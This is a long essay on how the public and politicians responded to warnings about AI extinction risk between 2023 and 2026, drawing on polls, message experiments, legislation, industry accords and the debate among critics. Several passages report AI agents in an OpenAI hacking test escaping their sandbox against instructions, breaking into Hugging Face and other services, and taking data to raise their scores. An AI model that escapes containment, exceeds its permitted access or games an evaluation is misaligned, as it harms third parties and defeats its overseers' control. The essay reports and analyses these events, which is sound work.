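The search data are weak evidence. Searches for most leading AI ethics researchers and organisations were at least as common after spring 2023 as before. In a statistical model, interest in existential risk appeared to reduce searches about copyright, increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, and have little effect on most other topics. But the model works only if nothing else affected both searches about existential risk and searches about the other topics, which the writer admitted was unrealistic.

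The grants are stronger evidence. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The foundation's support for Timnit Gebru's research institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without saying over what period.

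These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but not much else. Foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so the August decisions may have had little to do with the events of that spring. The money available for work on AI was also growing, and the ethics groups might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Conference papers are a better test for research because they cover more years and show each field's share of the total. The share on AI ethics rose slightly between 2020 and 2025 while the share on AI safety rose sharply, so the growth in safety's share must have come from other topics.

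The effect on legislators' time is the hardest to judge. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, which doesn't look like distraction. But at the British AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to existential risk. The forum writer counted this as some evidence that other concerns had received less attention, but thought it natural for an international meeting to discuss global dangers. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, has said that he was wrong, and that he doesn't think the argument has proved true of policy campaigns either.

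### Asking before and after

Other researchers have asked people the same question before and after a warning. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, did this with 500 Americans and Dutch people who read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction. According to its *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk*, the participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

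In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven news items. The average estimate rose after each item, by 4 to 11 percentage points. An article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect. Before seeing any of the items, 12.3% of these participants named AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction, compared with 6.9% in the first study four months earlier. News about ChatGPT and the pause letter may explain that rise, but the first study also included Dutch participants.

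Neither study had a control group. People who are asked the same question before and after a video about AI killing everyone can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. Others will give a different number the second time because they had no firm opinion. To separate these effects from the effect of the warning, researchers need a second group that answers the same questions twice but reads something irrelevant in between.

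For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts, the group behind the best-known surveys of AI researchers, asked Americans for their P(doom), showed them one of eleven short arguments, and asked again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It was presented as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but its only content was that AI might contribute a lot to the production of music. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, and two of the real ones did worse at raising estimates. The poll was small and scrappy, as AI Impacts acknowledges, but it suggests that a good part of the change in estimates in before-and-after studies is unrelated to what people read.

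This is especially a problem for one of the Observatory's measures, the share of people whose "awareness" increased. The Observatory counted anyone who moved AI up their list of possible causes of extinction as more aware, and anyone who moved it down as unaffected. Even if people had reordered their lists at random, the measure would have shown an increase. The rise in the average estimate doesn't have this flaw, and it was five times as large as in the AI Impacts poll. Articles and videos may well persuade people better than a single paragraph does, but nobody can tell how much better without a control.

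#### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarised the book's case in 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. Audience members then asked their own questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

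The 89 listeners chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of these, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 went up and six went down. The average rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but that 20-point shift overstates how much the typical listener moved.

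People who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are not typical. Even before the talk, their median estimate was ten times that of the AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. Self-selection alone can't explain why the same people gave higher estimates afterwards, but people who would never have attended might not show a similar rise. The missing half of the audience may have been less impressed. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, so some listeners may have given higher estimates out of politeness, although the survey was anonymous.

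Newcomers changed their estimates most, which is the best sign that the arguments themselves mattered. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, whereas random changes would have gone in both directions. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. These groups are tiny, though, and newcomers may also be the people most eager to agree with a confident speaker.

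### Which messages work best

Several campaign groups have compared different warnings, and their results suggest that talk of extinction is a poor way to mobilise the public.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

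This method produces a ranking, so it can't show whether the extinction messages failed to move people or only moved them less than the others did. Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One odd line about an AI therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental health category, and a weak message about extinction could have done the same to the extinction category. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of their own death, but messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, which that explanation doesn't easily account for. Their other suggestion, that runaway AI is too remote from anyone's experience, fits the results better.

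*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes a British trial that measured willingness to act. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The index seems to compare the harms with each other, so the 14 doesn't mean that extinction moved 14% of readers. Extinction came last in both the British and American studies. Job losses came first in America and well below the top in Britain, though the American messages didn't include environmental harm.

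Concrete stories also raise more concern than statistics. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Someone warning about extinction has no actual victim to describe, because it hasn't happened.

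#### Reassurance and trust

Few experiments have directly compared the effects of fear and hope. The clearest evidence on reassurance comes from an early round of the AI Impacts poll, in which counterarguments appeared below each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimate and 7 raised it, and those who lowered it had often called the argument for danger fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. Only 40 people took part in the early round, but the reversal suggests that a warning may have little effect once its audience has also heard the reply, as most people following a public debate eventually will.

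The evidence on whether trusted messengers are more persuasive is unclear. In the Existential Risk Observatory's second study, items from outlets that more than 80% of participants trusted, such as CNN and The Economist, mostly had a larger effect than items from Fox News, which 58% trusted. But only 50 people read or watched each item, and the items differed in much more than their outlet. Time published both the article that raised estimates most and one of the two that raised them least, so trust in the outlet can't be the whole explanation. Prolific's users also lean liberal, which may have put Fox at a disadvantage.

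In the AI Impacts poll, the argument that many experts are worried was less persuasive than any other, including the one about music. It gave a 5% chance of extinction as an example of expert opinion, while participants had started with an average estimate of 24%. Some of them may have lowered their estimates because they learned that the experts were less worried than they were, so the result may not mean that people distrust experts.

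### How long the effects last

No experiment has yet shown that a warning about extinction changes people's behaviour, or the policies they support, for more than a few days. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions in the same session as the headlines, and Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience at the event. The Observatory didn't measure how long the effects it found lasted. The Dutch panel study, which followed people for months, detected no effect of news coverage on their opinions of ChatGPT.

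Research on other subjects suggests that most of the effect would fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults spent an average of nine minutes discussing a political issue with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the change in their opinions remained. If the rise of 6.8 percentage points in the Observatory's first result faded at the same rate, it would shrink to between two and three points. It might fade faster, because reading an article takes less effort than arguing.

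*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a later study, found even less persistence. When researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 14% of the AI's effect remained, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. In a related experiment on charitable giving, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

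There is little evidence even about immediate effects on policy support. In YouGov's 2023 test of question wordings, quoting the fears expressed in the pause letter did not clearly change support for a pause. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about AI policy and invited some to sign a petition, but the main text of their article includes no results for either.

In the British trial, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of willingness to act than a promise. But that figure combines people who read about different kinds of harm, and some would have signed without reading anything. Signing also takes only a few seconds, and doesn't show that participants would still care a week later.

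The boldest claim about behaviour comes from an Opinium poll in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger warned that AI could kill everyone. Almost one in four British adults, and about a third of those aged 18 to 34, said such warnings had made them use AI less or give it up, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. The great majority of them had only cut down. But people are poor judges of why they changed a habit, and the poll has no comparison group who hadn't heard the warnings. Some respondents may have cut down because the tools disappointed them, or not cut down at all. AI companies could check this against their records of British customers' use before and after the warnings.

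## Political reactions to the warnings, 2023 to 2026

Politicians reacted to the warnings far more visibly than the people in the experiments did. Within eight months of the pause letter, governments had held an international summit and begun to set up institutes to test AI models. But they passed few laws that would stop anyone from building a dangerous system. Governments usually have several reasons to act, so the main evidence that a warning influenced them is the timing, what officials said, and whether their actions matched its recommendations.

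### Brussels and Bletchley

No government imposed the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter called for in March 2023, and no leading laboratory announced one. On 17 April, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the European Union's AI Act responded that they agreed with the letter's core message but not with its more alarmist claims. They asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a summit.

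Von der Leyen went further in her State of the Union address on 13 September. She quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction and proposed a global panel on AI, modelled on the one that assesses climate science. Her quotation is very direct evidence that the statement reached the top of a government, but the statement's effect on European law is harder to find. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and parliamentary committees had backed rules for large general-purpose models in May 2023, before the extinction statement came out. Those rules were more likely a response to ChatGPT.

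The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI safety summit on 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic two weeks earlier, and that meeting may have influenced him more than their signatures on the statement. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate and to meet again, but accepted no limits on development.

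Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, objected to the emphasis on extinction in a speech in London that week. She asked whether it was not existential for an older man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

The safety institutes were the most lasting result of the summit. Britain turned a taskforce it had created that spring into the first institute, and Harris announced an American counterpart. By July 2024 the American institute had drafted guidelines on how developers could keep people from using their models to harm public safety or national security, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Preventing such misuse is a narrower task than preventing extinction, and one that governments already understood.

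### California's bill

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, was the clearest attempt to address fears of an AI catastrophe through American law. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, which tied it directly to the warnings. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued them if their failures led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

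Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, which could give people a false sense of security if a smaller model proved just as dangerous.

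Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker law that grew out of the same campaign. It is mostly about disclosure, requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It omits the liability provisions that AI companies had opposed.

### The turn against safety language

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, which the blogger Chiang reproduces. The plan's stated goal was "global AI dominance". According to Gizmodo,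 an order issued in December was intended to limit state regulation of AI.

Some of this change began before Trump took office. *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order* (Harris, January 2025) recalled her speech in London and welcomed an order to speed up the building of data centres and power plants. Pew found Americans about as concerned in 2025 as the year before, so public opinion doesn't explain the change either.

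Despite the new language, both institutes kept testing models for their use in cyberattacks and weapons. The White House rejected talk of extinction, but in June 2026 it responded to a security problem with a tougher step than Biden had ever taken. It used export controls to force the shutdown of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to *AI #173*. Officials said that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards and complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had not taken the problem seriously enough. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met the leading companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules for advanced models, but kept those rules private.

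### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate but injured nobody. Soon afterwards, police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had threatened to burn down the building.

Altman published a blog post that day asking people to tone down their rhetoric. He linked the attack to a critical magazine article about him and to wider anxiety about AI, though he called that anxiety justified. Others in the industry blamed "doomers" more directly.

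According to federal prosecutors, the suspect was carrying a document that discussed humanity's "impending extinction" and advocated killing the heads of AI companies. If that description is accurate, his stated motive was fear of extinction. His lawyer said that he was in a mental health crisis. He had posted in an online chat run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI and condemned the attack. It is unclear from this evidence which warnings he took seriously or whether he would have turned violent over something else, and a very large number of people had heard the same warnings without attacking anyone.

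### The breach and the first calls to slow down

By the summer of 2026, some of the people building AI were asking for a way to slow it down. In June one of Anthropic's founders wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced work, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. He wanted this option because the company's models were getting better at designing their own successors. In July Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They said that society might need more time to deal with new risks, but that competition made it hard for a company to slow down alone, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*.

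That same month, AI agents escaped from what should have been an isolated environment, where OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents found a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software and used the flaw to reach the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might hold material related to the test. They then broke into its systems and took information that raised their scores, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm*.

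OpenAI disclosed the breach in late July and later acknowledged that the agents had also accessed four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed a similar case.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had been warning about AI all year. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to new data centres, citing "the safety of humanity" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Their announcement relied heavily on the OpenAI breach (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to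 Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). More than 1,000 agents took part in the breach, exchanging tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

Three days later, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

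### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the researchers developing the technology sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him as insisting that this was not a marketing stunt and that senior people sounded calmer in the press than in private.

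Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere, but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reports that he also saw grounds for hope, because he thought warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American laboratories more feasible.

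*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that after Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned, his Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger then estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. On 9 September, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this figure was "not unreasonable", according to the British magazine *Prospect*.

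In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing AI development. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the Hugging Face breach had shown agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei conceded that the damage was small, but worried that within 6 to 12 months (by September 2027) a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet.

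He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. With help from governments, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei still thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made "little sense" because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. Supporters of the pause could answer that a government needs years to prepare rules, and that rules were still being improvised in 2026.

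Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators too, in a post that Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Altman and Musk did not endorse the whole plan. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not address Amodei's first concern, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

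### The "hoax" posts

Trump first responded on 13 September, during a visit to Ireland, by blaming "negative forces" for talking about things that would not happen. The next day he called the warnings a hoax in a series of posts. *‘Will be bigger than internet’* (Hindustan Times) quotes one in which he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and described the idea of an AI takeover as wilder than the "Global Warming Scam". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports another in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also asked why company heads would want rules that could cripple their own businesses, and argued that slowing down would waste America's lead over China.

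David Sacks, an investor and podcaster who advises Trump on AI, had already attributed the warnings to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. After Coxon's resignation, he and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

Part of this is true. Many groups that warn about extinction share donors, and the executives who signed the July statement openly acted together. But a psyop would require someone to have planned the resignation, Hubinger's reply and the essay to manipulate the public, and Basu reports no evidence from Sacks that anyone did. Musk would also be unlikely to join a Democratic plot, since he was one of Trump's biggest donors in 2024.

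China's government was no more receptive. A spokesperson called Amodei's proposal unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors, according to KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026).

### The bill, the summit and the accord

Sanders and Casar unveiled the full bill on 23 September, with the support of several AI company employees. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

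Its definition of superintelligence is also very broad. According to MeriTalk's account of the summary, the term covers any system that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Most people would call that artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI had told reporters in early September that its newest model already qualified. If OpenAI was right, the ban might have applied to a product already on the market.

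Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington the next day. That morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (Department of Justice). Yet the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold further talks on risks and benefits by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the terms from the White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

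On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

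The accord, the Sanders bill and Amodei's essay dealt with the same fears in very different ways.

| | Who checks the companies | Limit on development | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Agreed limits on the speed of progress | Voluntary for Anthropic at first; governments to require it of others |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A new federal agency | A pause until rules exist; a permanent ban on superintelligence | Up to 20 years in prison; forced closure of companies |
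| White House accord | An outside auditor and a board committee | None | None |

The accord also left open who would choose the auditors and what standards they would apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies grading only their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). The accord resembles the voluntary commitments on testing that Biden obtained from seven companies in July 2023, in that the American government was again relying on companies' promises.

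In fifteen days, Trump went from saying that AI needed no guardrail except himself to signing a text that allows for turning the companies' promises into law. The White House held the meeting to address Americans' fears about AI, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The warnings therefore probably helped produce the accord, even though Trump kept denying the danger they described.

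The companies' behaviour also changed somewhat. On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back a model, Astra 6.1, because the model had failed internal safety tests. In November Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and govern the overall pace of development. He still considered a full pause neither feasible nor desirable.

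Some critics still wanted more. On 3 December Zvi objected, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that a company that races to the front to set a good example also draws its rivals into the race. Amodei acknowledges this tension but believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

### Why the reaction was so strong

Politicians, executives and journalists reacted much more strongly to Coxon and Hubinger than they had to similar warnings a year earlier. This needs explaining, because Coxon and Hubinger said little that Bostrom, Hinton and Yudkowsky had not said before, and the public's answers to repeated poll questions barely changed that September.

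The Hugging Face breach is the best single explanation for the political uproar. Sanders, Coxon and Amodei all cited it, and it gave a real event to discuss to people who had heard only hypothetical stories about runaway AI. But it explains the uproar only partly. Anthropic had called for the option of a slowdown in June, before the breach, because its models were improving so fast, and several weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the uproar. People still disagree about whether the breach showed that the agents were misaligned, as Amodei believes, or that the company had failed to secure its own test. Alberto argues that it made the danger feel real in either case.

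The source of the warning probably mattered too. Journalists could treat Coxon as a witness because he had just quit a job at one of the leading companies and his former colleague backed him up. *Prospect* suggests that his posts may have been the final straw after growing unease about AI, and criticizes reporters for assuming that the people who build the technology must know best.

Politicians could criticise AI companies at little risk, because people who already expect to lose work to AI have little reason to defend those companies. But job fears can't explain the timing of the political reaction, because they had been growing for years. Coxon and Hubinger were not warning about jobs, and the main provisions of Sanders's September bill concern control of AI rather than employment.

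Disputes over data centres explain why the White House took part in the accord better than they explain why the laboratories did. Local opposition to data centres came from both parties, and residents worried about electricity bills, water and land. Trump treated it and the fear of extinction as one movement, writing that the people who say AI will destroy the world are the same ones who call data centres bad for a neighbourhood. When he announced the accord, he promised that AI companies would help communities with their schools and teachers, which only makes sense as an answer to objections about data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reported the accord and data centres together.

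The midterm elections of 3 November gave politicians a reason to respond quickly, and some were already looking ahead to 2028. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a possible presidential candidate, published a plan to regulate AI on 22 September, and others released proposals within weeks. Very few voters had named AI as a top issue that summer, so these politicians probably expected it to become one, or wanted a position ready in case it did. The election doesn't explain why engineers and executives spoke out, unless one accepts Sacks's theory. Anthropic's call in June and the joint statement in July came well before the campaign's final weeks.

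## The case against the language of doom, and the replies

Donald Trump called the warnings of September 2026 a hoax, and his adviser David Sacks suspected a plot. More careful critics, many of them on the left or in universities, had been objecting to talk of extinction since 2023. Some of their arguments are about the warnings' effects on other people, and others are about whether the warnings are true. People who accept one of these arguments often reject another.

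### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes a passage in which Vinsel complains about journalists and professors who keep a start-up's picture of extraordinary change but swap its benefits for dangers. His original targets were outside critics, including academics who win grants to study the ethics of whatever companies are currently promoting.

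Criticism of this kind can help a company even when the critic is hostile to it. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* gives the example of Facebook, whose sales pitch to advertisers benefited from alarm about disinformation, because a few targeted posts that could swing an election could presumably also sell products. The journalist Brian Merchant applied the same reasoning to OpenAI. He thought the company didn't need to worry about scaring off customers, because it was selling fearsome power.

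The British writer Richard Seymour made a fuller version of the case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger mean what they say. He argues that their fear serves the industry anyway, because it makes AI look important enough to deserve an enormous share of society's money. He also argues that "the risk is the justification" for conscientious people to build AI before less conscientious people do.

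The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls this style of publicity "doom trolling". In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on AI that might improve itself beyond human control. Newport compares this to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about the problem while less cautious carmakers existed. He argues that if AI companies believe their products might destroy the economy or the species, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

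The dilemma leaves out the companies' own argument, which is that AI is dangerous, that somebody will build it regardless, and that it will be less dangerous if a careful company is in front. This argument may be wrong, and it is certainly convenient for the companies, but a person can sincerely believe it. Oil companies are also a better comparison than Ford, as one reader of Newport's blog suggested. They knew in the 1970s that their business was dangerous and hid it, and a company that publishes its fears at least compares well with them.

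By September Newport had moved away from the cynical explanation. He writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that, after talking to people connected to the companies, he came to believe that a commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behaviour. Seymour had also granted that the September warnings were sincere.

Many of the people who warn also have nothing to sell. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about superintelligence long before there were chatbots to advertise, and Hinton left Google to speak more freely. The writer Andrew Doyle mentions two others who resigned. Jan Leike, head of alignment at OpenAI, left in 2024, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who had run a safeguards team at Anthropic, quit in February 2026 and said he meant to study poetry. Leike soon joined Anthropic,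 so a resignation isn't always a sacrifice, but Sharma's plan is hard to explain as marketing.

Many of the people who warn about AI aren't doing it to sell anything. Seymour's claim about the effect of the warnings could still be true, and nobody seems to have measured that effect. The warnings seem to be poor advertising to the public, since some people told a British pollster that they had used AI less because of them. Investors may react differently. But an advertisement can be true, so even proof that the warnings attract investment wouldn't show that the danger is imaginary.

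### Whether a program can have goals

Seymour's second argument, which matters more, is about the machines themselves. Bostrom's scenario needs an AI that pursues a goal. Seymour says that a large language model has no more goals than a thermostat, because it is a fixed function with no inner life and no persistence over time. Researchers may say that it "wants" something because this helps them predict its output. But then the goal is only their description of a pattern, and a description can't cause new goals such as staying switched on or gathering resources. He thinks the warnings depend on confusing this descriptive sense of "goal" with the literal one.

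Chess programs are a problem for this argument. A chess program doesn't want to win in any sense Seymour would accept, yet it will give up its queen to force checkmate. It finds that sacrifice by searching for ways to win, not because its programmers wrote it in, and a stronger program finds more such moves. Any process that searches for means to an end can produce intermediate aims like this, whether or not it has an inner life.

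Today's agents are persistent too. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport explains that an agent relies on an ordinary program, which sends a language model a description of the goal and the current state of affairs and prompts it for the next step. The program carries out that step, updates the description and prompts the model again. The model may be a fixed function, as Seymour says, but the program around it can keep working toward a goal for days.

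The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to do well on a hacking test, and they came up with attacking another company on their own. They had explicit instructions to stay off the web, according to Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), in which Leigh Phillips answers the critics of AI warnings from the left. Seymour, whose essay is summarized in Italian in Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), says of the breach that OpenAI had connected the models to tools and loosened their restrictions, so the programs did what people had set them up to do. This is a good argument for blaming OpenAI, but nobody had set the agents up to attack Hugging Face, and people worry about exactly this kind of unplanned step.

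Newport draws a narrower lesson from the breach. He says agents like these have hacking tools, a model with its guardrails removed, few checks, and days without supervision. Millions of programmers use tamer agents, and he cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of coding-agent records that found no high-severity incidents. He wants companies to stop building the dangerous kind, which he compares to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. The scan is reassuring about ordinary coding agents but less so about the future, because Newport himself says the companies are rushing to give the dangerous kind more power and autonomy.

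### Harms that already exist

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. They accuse corporate laboratories of publishing junk science that steers regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Timnit Gebru made a similar complaint about the pause letter in 2023. Prospect quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as saying that regulation built around "a future fantasy" loses sight of where the real power lies.

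Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) describes a more direct harm from exaggeration. When people overstate what AI can do, armies and hospitals start using it before it is ready, and staff who don't know the technology believe it when it is wrong. This argument seems to me better than the one about distraction, because it doesn't assume that people can worry about only one thing. But it works best against boasts about AI, not warnings, since a hospital manager who hears that AI may deceive its users ought to become more careful.

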